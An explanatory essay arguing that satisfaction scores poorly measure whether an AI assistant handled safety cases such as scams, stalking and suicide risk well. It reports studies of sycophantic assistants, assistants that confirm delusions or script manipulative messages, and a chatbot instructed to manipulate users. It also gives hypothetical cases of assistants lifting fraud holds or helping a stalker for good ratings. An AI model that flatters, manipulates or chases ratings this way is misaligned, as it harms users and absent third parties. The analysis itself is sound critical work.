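# Why customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an AI handled a safety case well

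## Safety cases, satisfaction scores and protective outcomes

Companies usually judge a customer-facing AI assistant by asking customers to rate it. After a chat about a late parcel, for example, the customer might see a five-star scale, a thumbs up and thumbs down, or a survey of two or three questions. The company averages the answers and uses them to compare months or assistants. This works reasonably well for a late parcel because the customer knows as well as anyone whether it arrived.

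Some conversations concern danger instead. A *safety case* is a conversation or support request in which someone may come to serious harm. (Engineers use the same words for something unrelated, a written argument that a system is safe.) Four examples:

- A student who wants help with an overdue essay tells a chatbot, a few messages in, that they have been thinking about suicide.
- A woman cannot get into her email because the former partner who stalks her has changed the password. He may be writing to the same support desk, claiming to be her.
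- A man asks his bank to release a payment. The "investment adviser" on his other phone is a fraudster.
- A customer wants a refund for a power bank that swells and gets hot when it charges, and mentions that it is still plugged in beside the bed.

These people appear to want an essay, a password, a payment and a refund. A company can satisfy all these requests without reducing the danger.

### What companies count

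A *satisfaction score* is a person's own rating of an interaction. Customer-service teams call it CSAT and often report it as the share of rated conversations that got a 4 or 5 out of 5. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Customer satisfaction* reprints the definition from ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, which describes satisfaction as the customer's perception of how far the company has met their expectations. The notes to that definition add that customers may not know what they expect until they get it, that a lack of complaints does not prove satisfaction, and that a company can meet every requirement it agreed with a customer and still leave them unhappy. The definition does not require the expectation to be a good one to meet, so a bank could satisfy the man with the fraudster on the line by sending the money as he expects.

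Most customers never rate anything. *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, from the makers of Fin, the software company Intercom's support assistant, reports that only 8% of conversations got a rating. So companies also compute a *sentiment score*, a software estimate of how pleased the person was, based on the transcript. *Are You Measuring CSAT for AI?*, from Execs In The Know, a trade body for customer-service managers, describes firms trying both surveys written for AI chats and sentiment data as a stand-in.

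The software can score the tone of the messages or try to judge the whole exchange. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had a language model do both on 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, and the two readings disagreed in 44% of them. Both can be wrong. One customer, whose donation had gone out twice, stayed courteous, got no refund and rated the conversation 1, but the model had recorded a neutral tone and estimated the customer's satisfaction at 4. A sentiment score is at best a guess at a rating, so it shares the flaws of ratings as a guide to danger.

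The same dashboards show two other measures that sound closer to what matters, *deflection* and *resolution*. Deflection is the share of queries that never reach a human. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* says deflection gives no information about customer outcomes, though Fin sells the competing measure, resolution. Resolution should mean that the customer's problem went away, but vendors define it more loosely. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if, after the assistant's last answer, the customer either writes something like "ok thanks" or leaves without asking for more help. This includes customers who leave frustrated, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the chat to a person. Intercom drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. SparrowDesk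 (2026), another vendor, waits for 24 hours of silence before counting a resolution.

Under these rules, a conversation counts as resolved if a person mentions suicidal thoughts, gets a helpline number and closes the window, unless the company has a rule that hands such chats to a human. Someone who stops writing about a parcel has probably stopped worrying about it, but in a safety case silence could mean almost anything.

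### Experience, handling and outcome

A score on a safety case might measure three things. The *person's experience* covers whether the exchange was quick and kind, and whether they got what they came for. *Adequate handling* means that the response met the standard for the case, given what anyone could know at the time, whatever happened later. The *protective outcome* is whether someone then prevented, reduced or stopped the harm.

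Satisfaction scores measure customers' experience. A company that uses them to judge handling or outcomes is using a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to get. More direct measures exist but cost more. In *expert review*, qualified people assess how recorded cases were handled, using written criteria and a rule for settling disagreements. *Outcome follow-up* means finding out, after a set time, what happened to the people in the cases.

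A satisfaction score labelled "outcome" does not necessarily measure what happened to the customer. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) used a language model to score 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm. The model gave each conversation an overall satisfaction score, plus separate scores for the agent, the outcome, the product and the effort the customer had to make. The outcome score measured how satisfied the customer seemed with the resolution. The separate scores were closely correlated, at 0.84 to 0.94 in the conversations where the model could score all of them. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rank every conversation identically. The model may have caused some of this correlation, since the customers did not fill in five separate ratings themselves.

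Handling and outcome also come apart from each other. In May 2025 a New Zealand bank flagged a $5,000 payment as suspicious and rang the customer, Joanna, who said she had authorised it. The bank let it go. A second $5,000 followed four days later, and Joanna then realised that she had sent both to a scammer. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank not to blame for scam loss, but its communication was poor* (2025) gives the finding that nothing in the circumstances pointed to a scam. So the bank handled the payments adequately and the money went anyway. (The ombudsman thought much less of what came next, which included freezing Joanna's accounts for four months with hardly a word of explanation.)

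A badly handled case can also end without harm, by luck. An assistant that tells the owner of the swelling power bank to keep charging it until the courier comes has handled the case badly, even though the power bank may well not catch fire.

A count of outcomes cannot simply replace satisfaction ratings. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a response was, and even large totals mislead when people turn to a service because they are already at high risk. A crisis line will see more deaths among its callers than a bank's help desk will, and blaming the crisis line for those deaths is an error called *confounding by indication*.

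Financial regulators have faced the same problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to monitor whether their customers get good outcomes. Its *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) warns that collecting data and listing metrics does not by itself show that customers are getting good outcomes. Some firms it reviewed had used measures such as conversion rates as a proxy for customer outcomes without defining a good outcome. According to PwC's *At a glance*, the FCA's earlier review of insurers counted it as poor practice to rely too heavily on one type of data, such as complaint numbers or net promoter scores (how likely customers say they are to recommend a firm). The FCA does not object to customer feedback itself. One firm it praised in 2026 used feedback alongside complaints, performance data and direct testing of outcomes.

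### The payment hold

A customer has spent three weeks talking to a scammer who claims to be an investment adviser. He tries to send his savings of £40,000, and the bank puts the payment on hold. The scammer told him this would happen and coached him to say that the money is for building work, that nobody is helping him and that he is in a hurry. He opens the bank's app and asks the AI assistant to lift the hold.

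A customer might give an assistant five stars for lifting a hold on his account and one star for keeping it, even though he keeps his savings only if the hold stays in place.

The customer is invented, but the situation is common. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves, rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. Investment scams accounted for £221.5 million of the total. UK Finance notes that people who believe in the payee are likely to go ahead regardless of warnings.

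Cover stories also appear in complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. In one case, HSBC questioned a Mr L about a payment, and he gave inaccurate answers. The investigator thought that the bank had intervened appropriately and could not reasonably have uncovered the scam. Mr L disagreed, and said that better questions would have exposed the cover story. In another case, Bank of Scotland had told a Mr A that if anyone had asked him to lie, it was likely a scam. He gave inaccurate information and paid.

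Some scam victims remain unconvinced even by interventions much stronger than a chatbot's warning. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman dealt with a Mr S, who still did not believe that it was fraud after his bank had blocked his accounts and the police had met him in person. Since July 2025, a Singapore law has let police order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who insist, against the evidence, that nobody is scamming them (Chua, 2025, *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore*). *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, a parliamentary answer from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports 12 orders by 15 February 2026, only one of which the authorities had lifted because they judged the person to be out of danger. Few of the people under these orders are likely to have rated the intervention highly.

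A hold of the ordinary kind is temporary, and its purpose is to buy time. British banks used to be able to warn a customer but generally had to carry out a valid instruction; Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, describe the change that lets a bank delay a suspect payment so that the customer can reconsider. The delay can run for an extra 72 hours. According to MoneyWeek's *Banks given additional 72 hours to investigate suspicious payments*, the bank needs reasonable grounds for suspicion and has to tell the customer how to unblock the payment. So the assistant has more to do than say yes or no, and what it does with the time can change both the rating and the result. All four combinations are possible:

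| | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | The assistant keeps the hold and explains the warning signs well enough that he rings his daughter, who talks him out of it. Five stars, savings safe. | The assistant lifts the hold. Five stars, savings gone. |
| **Not satisfied** | The assistant keeps the hold and he is furious, but the payment never goes. One star, savings safe. | The assistant keeps the hold and gives no reason. He sends the money by another route. One star, savings gone. |

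Customers do get around holds, as in the bottom right-hand cell. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026) describes Antonio, who fell for a scam and a week later, on a Friday, asked his bank to move $500,000 so that he could buy gold. The bank refused and did not clearly tell him why until Monday. On Tuesday he arranged the payment by other means. Nothing in the case shows that the gold was a scam, and the delay cost him $5,000 in exchange-rate movements. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to hold the money but that its service was neither prompt nor efficient. A one-star rating from a customer like Antonio could be a complaint about the hold or about the delay in explaining it, and the company cannot tell which from the rating.

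To see how averaging affects satisfaction scores, suppose 1,000 customers ask an assistant to lift a hold, 50 of them are scam victims, and everyone leaves a rating.

- Assistant A lifts every hold. Everyone gives five stars, so the average is 5.0, and 50 people lose their savings.
- Assistant B keeps 100 holds, 50 on scams and 50 on false alarms, and explains nothing. Those 100 customers give one star and the rest give five. The average is 4.6.
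- Assistant C keeps the same 100 holds but explains them well enough that half of those customers give five stars after all. The average is 4.8.

If nobody bypasses the hold, B and C protect the same 50 people. The scores rank C above B, which is fair because C treats people better, but they also rank A first.

### The claim

In safety cases, satisfaction is a weak proxy for protection. It is not a worthless measure, and it is not always an inverse one.

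"Weak" means that the rating gives little information about whether the person ended up safer. A company could show the claim to be wrong by checking ratings against what actually happened, case by case, and finding that the two reliably rise and fall together. The payment hold does not prove the claim, since it shows only that satisfaction and protection can part, and how often they do is a question for data. There are three reasons to expect it to be often:

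1. Ratings can reward bad answers. The customer rates the chat within minutes, while the harm may take far longer to show. UK Finance reports that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes need years to realise what happened, so the five stars for lifting the hold are quite sincere. AI assistants add a difficulty of their own in *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests.
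2. The people who matter most may not rate. Someone in a crisis, or someone whose partner checks their phone, has more pressing things to do than fill in a survey. If those who answer differ from those who do not, the average is off, an error known as *non-response bias*, and a safety case that ended very badly may leave no rating at all.
3. Rewarding the score can widen the gap. A bank that only glances at its stars loses little by their weakness. If it picks between assistants by average rating, it picks A, and if it then adjusts A to earn still more stars, it has a standing reason to stop placing holds.

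## Why a harmful answer can get a good rating

A harmful answer can get a good rating in three ways. Customers may not be able to see the harm yet, they may find the safe answer more annoying than the dangerous one, or the danger may be to someone else, who never gets the survey.

Sending the survey a month later would catch some of the harm that takes time to show, but it would still miss harm to people other than the customer. A stalker who used the AI's answer to get into his former partner's email would still be pleased with it a month later.

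### Harm that has not shown yet

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before paying, and a diner can judge soup after eating it. With a *credence good*, the buyer may never be able to judge it. A mechanic replaces a part, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell whether the old part would have lasted another ten years. She relies on the mechanic both to say what the car needs and to supply it, so a polite mechanic who overcharges may have very satisfied customers.

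Protective advice is also hard for customers to judge. If a bank keeps a hold in place and the customer drops the investment, he never sees the loss he avoided and may go on believing that the bank cost him a fortune. The owner of the swelling power bank stops charging it and nothing catches fire, but probably nothing would have caught fire that evening anyway, so she can't tell whether the advice was good or overly cautious.

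Customers can eventually judge harmful advice more easily than protective advice, because those who lose their savings will usually find out. Surveying customers later would therefore lower the scores of some harmful answers, but they would still have little reason to raise the scores of protective ones.

AI companies can check in their own data how people rate conversations that may be leading them astray. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, by which they mean that a conversation could distort one of three things:

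- The user's beliefs. The assistant might confirm, for example, that the user's relatives and the police are secretly working together to follow them.
- The user's value judgements. The user might leave it to the assistant to decide whether a boyfriend is a bad person.
- The user's actions. The user might send an ex a message that the assistant wrote from start to finish.

A language model graded each conversation on all three as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-point scale.

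Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis or imminent danger. The potential for distortion was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users.

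The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, dated late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up among conversations with moderate or severe potential to the share across all rated conversations. They did the same for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user reporting what they had done.

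| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The top row is the most worrying for safety cases. These users had apparently come to believe something false with the assistant's help, yet they rated the conversation better than the average user did. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found people who had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs. Some had lost money or were in legal trouble. Most still believed what the assistant had confirmed, so they saw no reason to give it a low rating.

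Ratings fell when users acted on the assistant's answer and later regretted it. These users had sent a romantic interest or a family member a message the assistant had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them. This is good evidence that people mark down harm once they notice it. It is much weaker evidence of how often they notice, because the software could find these cases only when the user returned to the same conversation and said what had happened. It could not distinguish someone who sent the message, regretted it and never reopened the chat from any other customer.

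The study has other limits. The thumbs ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked a recipe at the start and ignored the assistant's verdict on her sister at the end. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who discuss their personal lives with an assistant could also rate generously in general, although the pattern held across all the subjects people talked about.

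A bigger difficulty is that a conversation can score high on disempowerment potential without being dangerous. An assistant that firmly tells someone to leave a violent partner is prescribing a relationship decision, which counts towards the score, but the advice may be right. Sharma and colleagues themselves think that a person's immediate safety should come before their empowerment in an acute crisis. So some of the well-rated conversations in the sample may have deserved their thumbs up, though that is less plausible where the assistant had confirmed a delusion.

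The researchers also tested whether training an assistant on human preferences makes it more likely to give disempowering answers. Developers commonly train a *preference model* to predict how much people will like an answer, then use its scores to train the assistant. If people like disempowering answers, the preference model should give those answers higher scores.

To find out, the researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user invites a disempowering reply, for instance by asking to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to get one. Another version of Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and a grader marked which replies supported disempowerment. The preference model then picked the reply it scored highest from a few of these, and again from larger sets, up to all 32. If it strongly favoured disempowering replies, it would have picked them more often as the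 sets grew.

The preference model chose disempowering replies about as often as they came up, so it did not show the strong preference for them that the thumbs data suggested. It did not reduce their share either, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. This result is only rough, because the prompts were artificial and the grader sometimes gave different marks to replies with no apparent difference.

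### When the safe answer is the annoying one

People can prefer an answer that risks harm even when the harm is easy to see. For example, a man with chest pain at two in the morning wants to hear that it's indigestion. The assistant tells him to call an ambulance, and he spends the night in a hospital corridor before learning that it was indigestion. He has good reason to give the advice one star, even though it was right given what anyone knew at the time.

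Other protective responses have similar drawbacks. A student who asked for help with an essay may not want a direct question about suicide, though some will be relieved to be asked. A bank customer whose payment is on hold has to explain himself to a machine. Doctors face the same problem when patients want antibiotics for a cold.

The bluntest protective response is to refuse. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with the made-up answers they are meant to prevent. The researchers showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. Some of the answers were correct, and others were plausible inventions that the researchers had deliberately produced and checked to be false. One group saw only those two kinds of answer. The other groups also got two or four refusals among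 the 18, with or without a reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 3.8 | About 3.9 |
| Invented answer | About 3.0 | About 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 | Not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 | Not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | Not asked |

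People could tell, on average, that the invented answers were less accurate, but they were still much happier with them than with a refusal. If a company replaced invented answers with bare refusals, it would give out less false information, but satisfaction with each of those responses would drop by about 1.8 points out of 5.

This table gives some support for using ratings, since correct answers were rated highest. When people have some idea of whether an answer is right, their satisfaction partly reflects it. Satisfaction is a worse measure when no honest answer can give the person what they asked for, as is usual in a safety case. For example, the assistant can't offer the scam victim a safe way to send his money to the scammer.

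Giving a reason for a refusal improved ratings, but only when refusals were rare. Most customers will seldom encounter a safety refusal, so a bank that explains its hold might reasonably hope for this benefit. Even so, a refusal with a reason scored about a point lower than an invented answer.

These refusals also offered no help. The AI said it could not answer, sometimes with a reason, and moved on. A good reply in a safety case offers some other help, such as a call from the fraud team or a helpline number, and might score much better. The questions also had nothing at stake, and Nahar and colleagues want the experiment repeated with questions that have real stakes.

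At the end, they also asked participants whether the AI was likeable, competent and trustworthy, and whether they would use it again. People disliked the individual refusals, but the groups did not differ significantly in these overall ratings. A company that surveys its customers once a year about the assistant overall might therefore find that refusals don't lower satisfaction. But satisfaction scores usually come from single conversations, and in a safety case the refusal may be most of the conversation.

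An assistant can avoid friction without inventing anything, simply by taking the user's side. Several experiments have tested how people rate that kind of sycophancy. In the best known, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied arguments between people. They ran it in two versions:

1. They gave 804 people a dilemma from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum.
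2. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Half of the participants got a version that took their side about as readily as commercial models do. The other half got a version that didn't.

Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. But they became more certain that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. This willingness was 28% lower among people who read about somebody else's dilemma and 10% lower among people who discussed their own. In the live chats, users rated the sycophantic AI about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale, while their willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower.

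This experiment is closer to direct evidence than the Claude data because the researchers randomly assigned people to the AIs, and the ratings and the damage came from the same people in the same conversation. The damage was mild, though, because the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. They also asked people what they would do straight after the conversation, but didn't check who later apologised. In some of those conflicts, the participant may have been right.

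Later experiments suggest that people don't simply reward flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective AI, a baseline AI, a mildly sycophantic AI and a strongly sycophantic AI on everyday tasks. The objective AI got the lowest average satisfaction (3.76, against 4.41 for the baseline) and scored below the baseline on trust (3.73 against 4.26). But the baseline also beat both sycophantic AIs on average satisfaction and trust. An assistant may therefore be able to get good ratings without flattering anyone, as long as it isn't too objective.

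The objective AI may have been rated lower partly because of its tone. Participants rated the respect it showed them at 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic AI. If so, a company could recover some of the lost points by having the AI say the same things more kindly. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because people exchanged about as many messages with the objective AI as with the others.

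The appeal of a sycophantic AI also lasts longer than a single chat. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. People generally preferred to take advice from close friends and family, but compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted the full three weeks.

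Feeling understood by the AI accounted for more than half of the effect, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for about half (the two overlap). Becoming more certain did not explain it. People seem to have valued being listened to, which is reasonable and may be what a frightened person needs. A satisfaction score can measure whether people felt listened to fairly well, but it can't show whether the advice they got was good.

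Pleasant advice doesn't always do harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions to make in 30 settings to test the common fear that a sycophantic AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The AI's advice was sycophantic, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results are consistent with users learning from the advice and, on average, discounting the flattery, while still reacting to it at the margin.

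This is a valid objection to assuming that sycophantic advice must be harmful. It is compatible with the experiments on interpersonal conflict, because sycophantic advice could be better than no advice and still worse than candid advice. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with candid advice, which is also the comparison a company makes when it chooses between two assistants.

However, users may not reliably make allowances in safety cases. The man with the £40,000 already expects the bank to obstruct him, so if the assistant agrees with him, he is unlikely to wonder whether it is just being nice.

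### When somebody else is in danger

So far the person giving the rating has been the person at risk. Often it's someone else.

For example, a woman's former partner has changed her email password. He contacts the support desk, claims to be her, and answers the security questions correctly because he lived with her for six years. The assistant gives him a new recovery code, and he rates the conversation five stars. The rating accurately reflects his satisfaction, and he will never revise it because he already knows exactly what he got.

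The next day she writes in herself. This time the assistant properly freezes the account, asks for proof of identity and passes the case to a specialist. She has lost a day, she is frightened, and the check will take until Thursday, so she gives the assistant one star. The earlier conversation, which put her in danger, has a top score, so anyone reviewing low scores to find failures will start with the conversation that began to help her.

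A harmful answer can get a good rating even when the user means no harm. A father might ask late at night whether his toddler, who may have swallowed a button battery, can wait until morning. She can't, because these batteries can cause severe burns inside a child within hours. If the assistant says she can wait, it saves him a late drive, and he may give it a thumbs up before he goes to bed. In another case, a dating site suspends a man after a woman reports him for threats, and he asks the assistant to restore his account. He will get a survey about that conversation and she won't, although she has far more at stake.

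Companies should read victims' complaints, but these complaints are seldom linked to the chat that caused the harm, and victims may not know that the chat took place.

Research on ratings includes few cases like the stalker's. Sharma and colleagues filtered out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the reasonable ground that an assistant shouldn't empower those users. As a result, we can learn little from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down data about how abusers rate the help they get.

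The evidence is better for ordinary quarrels, where the absent person is a flatmate or a sister. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, which had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. On average, the models said the poster was not to blame in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models several thousand statements describing potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act.

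An exploratory analysis compared what the two AIs in the experiments wrote. The sycophantic one mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which could explain why people became less willing to make amends. Users rated its replies higher, but the person who might have been owed an apology had no say in the rating.

The Claude conversations also often involved people who weren't present. When the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking. It called partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side of the story, and some users ended relationships based on what it said. Other users had it script their messages to a love interest, down to how many hours to wait before replying, and some of those scripts included manipulation tactics. The people receiving the messages didn't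 know an AI had written them and couldn't rate its answers.

To detect this kind of harm, the company would have to ask someone outside the conversation, or have a qualified person read the conversation with that outsider in mind. Giving the survey better timing, friendlier wording and a higher response rate would not help.

### What happens to ratings when a chatbot manipulates people

If satisfaction ratings can reveal harm at all, they should fall when a chatbot tries to manipulate its users. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind that can be used to check this, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and gave each a question about public policy, investment or health supplements.

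About a third of the participants read a set of cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to steer them towards one side. In half of those chats, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as playing on fear or guilt, making false promises or inventing a deadline. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy chats, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't.

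Afterwards, participants said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was helpful, that they had enjoyed the conversation and that it had given them a balanced view. The arrows run from the chatbot without orders to manipulate to the one with them:

| Subject | Helpful | Enjoyable | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.71 → 3.16 | 2.90 → 3.21 | 2.48 → 2.64 |
| Finance | 3.90 → 4.06 | 3.81 → 3.97 | 3.56 → 3.47 |
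| Policy | 4.25 → 4.24 | 4.08 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.50 |

Ratings for helpfulness and enjoyment rose in health and finance and stayed the same in policy. Akbulut and colleagues compare the ratings across subjects but do not test the difference between the two chatbots. Their figures do allow a rough check. With over a thousand people in each group, chance would typically shift these averages by about 0.05 or 0.06. Helpfulness ratings rose by around seven times that amount in health and around three times in finance.

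Health is the striking case because the manipulative chatbot changed more minds there, and people also found it more helpful. Among those who had started out preferring the other supplement, 55% changed their minds when the chatbot had been told to manipulate them and 41% when it had not.

People may have rated the manipulative chatbot higher because it was livelier, not because they enjoy manipulation. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable when it had no instructions to manipulate them, and the researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it stiff. The instructions to manipulate may have made it less stiff. Either way, a company tracking satisfaction would see a higher score.

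Both chatbots had a hidden agenda, so the experiments cannot show how a manipulative assistant would compare with an honest one, which might have been rated higher than both. The funds and supplements were also fictional and only small bonuses were at stake, so switching from one sleeping pill to another did participants no harm. The experiments show that more manipulation does not necessarily lower a rating, but they do not establish that people can't detect manipulation.

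People did notice a difference when the question was specific enough. Those who discussed policy with the more manipulative chatbot rated it less balanced, and the gap was about four times what chance would usually produce. They also agreed less strongly that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves (3.50 against 3.64). In finance the drop in balance was small enough to be chance, and in health the manipulative chatbot seemed slightly more balanced. Policy was also the only subject where people could draw on some knowledge of their own. They had probably heard arguments about facial recognition or the minimum wage before, but nobody had heard of the supplements.

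## Missing ratings and scores inferred from transcripts

Participants in the manipulation experiments rated the chatbot because that was part of the study. Most customers close the window without rating anything.

The 8% that Fin reports comes from companies that use Intercom's satisfaction survey. They sent it after 39% of conversations, and customers answered 21% of the time. Intercom published these numbers to promote a replacement for surveys, but other counts from support chats and coding assistants are even lower:

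- 6% at the consumer-goods firm that Hong and Potteiger studied, and 5.55% at Potteiger's fundraising platform. Both studies come from Dimension Labs, which sells transcript analysis.
- About 5% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, according to Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* The agent's chat window asked for a rating after every piece of work.
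- 2% for an internal coding assistant at Google, where Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted the conversations in which programmers clicked a thumbs up or down.

Companies can collect more ratings by asking more users for them. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes an Alexa chatbot that asked users for a score from 1 to 5 at the end, and 43% of conversations longer than a couple of turns got one. Intercom's survey doesn't go out for 61% of conversations, so those customers have no chance to respond. A bank that sends no survey after a chat with its fraud team has chosen not to have ratings for those chats.

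### Who stays silent

A low response rate doesn't bias the average rating if customers who don't respond would have given the same ratings, on average, as those who do. The non-response bias is the share of customers who don't respond multiplied by the gap between the average rating respondents gave and the average the others would have given. If 92% don't respond and would have given one star less on average, the published average is 0.92 stars too high.

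Nobody can observe that gap directly, since customers who don't respond leave no ratings. Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, estimated it by finding the pattern of answering that best reproduced the response rates of all 717 surveys. They estimated that about 70% of the most satisfied patients answered, compared with about 20% of those with satisfaction between 3 and 7 out of 10. The least satisfied were only slightly more likely to answer than the middle group. Average scores were therefore too high, especially at the hospitals with the lowest scores. But the bias hardly changed the order of the hospitals, so a biased survey may still be good enough to compare similar services.

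The evidence from AI assistants is mixed on whether people who leave ratings differ from those who don't. Hong and Potteiger's model estimated satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. Fin's own AI scores were also higher for rated than unrated conversations with human agents, but not for conversations with the AI assistant. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated coding sessions on 15 features. People who left ratings had written more messages, but the agent's failures and the users' frustration looked similar in both groups.

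Non-response is more worrying in safety cases than in ratings of a coding assistant, where it may not matter much. In a safety case, the danger itself can stop someone from answering. A person who has died or is in hospital won't fill in a survey. A woman whose former partner reads her email may not dare to open one, and the survey could reveal to him that she asked for help. Someone who has lost his savings to a scammer may be too ashamed to discuss it, or may not have realised yet and so see no reason to complain.

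Researchers who follow people at risk stop hearing from many of them, despite repeated reminders or questionnaires. For *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues (2018) recruited 418 Australian adults with suicidal thoughts. At six weeks, 46% did not complete the questionnaire, and at one year, 66% did not. Those who dropped out had been more depressed at the start and had reported more suicidal behaviour. The researchers could not find out whether any of them had died by suicide.

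Two other trials show a similar pattern:

- In *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Solution-Focused Brief Chat Treatment for Depressed Adolescents*, about half of the 263 participants missed the second follow-up. They had had more thoughts of suicide at the start than those who completed it.
- *Effectiveness of a nurse-led hospital-to-home transitional care intervention for older adults* followed 127 people with several illnesses and symptoms of depression. A year later 49 were missing from the study, of whom 17 had died, 17 could not be reached and 7 were in hospital.

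People who ignore a routine survey can also be at higher risk. Mattila, Parkkari and Rimpelä (2007), in *Adolescent survey non-response and later risk of death*, used the national death register to follow 78,609 Finnish teenagers for an average of 11 years. Those who hadn't answered the survey died at twice the rate of those who had. In Scotland, Gorman, Leyland and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Representativeness of Population-Sampled Health Surveys Through Linkage to Administrative Data*, found that people who took part in health surveys had less alcohol-related harm and fewer deaths than the general population.

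But the people who drop out are not always the ones in most danger. In *Efficacy of BrighterSide, a Self-Guided App for Suicidal Ideation*, 80% of app users with milder suicidal thoughts dropped out, compared with 59% of similar people who didn't get the app. Perhaps some of the app users felt they no longer needed it. *Interpersonal theory of suicide* tracked suicide attempts among 308 people for a year and got complete information from only 57% of them. The rest did not differ from this group on any of the study's measures, although two participants had died by suicide before the first follow-up.

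These studies followed people for weeks or years, while most satisfaction surveys appear as soon as the chat ends. If a company waits a month so that any harm has time to appear, fewer customers will answer, and those who don't may include the people who were harmed most.

### What an 8% sample can show

Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company, 800 leave a rating, and 696 of those (87%) are satisfied. Based on the ratings alone, the share of all customers who were satisfied could be anywhere from about 7%, if the 9,200 who left no rating were all dissatisfied, to about 99%, if they were all satisfied.

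Few people would believe the lower bound of 7% for a parcel company, but their doubt would come from something other than the ratings. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of customers who gave no rating, here 92 percentage points. A company with ten million customers and the same response rate would get the same bounds. With Alexa's 43% response rate, the bounds would narrow to 37% and 94%.

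Making an assumption about the customers who gave no rating narrows the range much faster. If the company assumes that between 60% and 95% of them were satisfied, the overall share of satisfied customers must be between 62% and 94%. Nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption, and companies have little basis for making one in safety cases.

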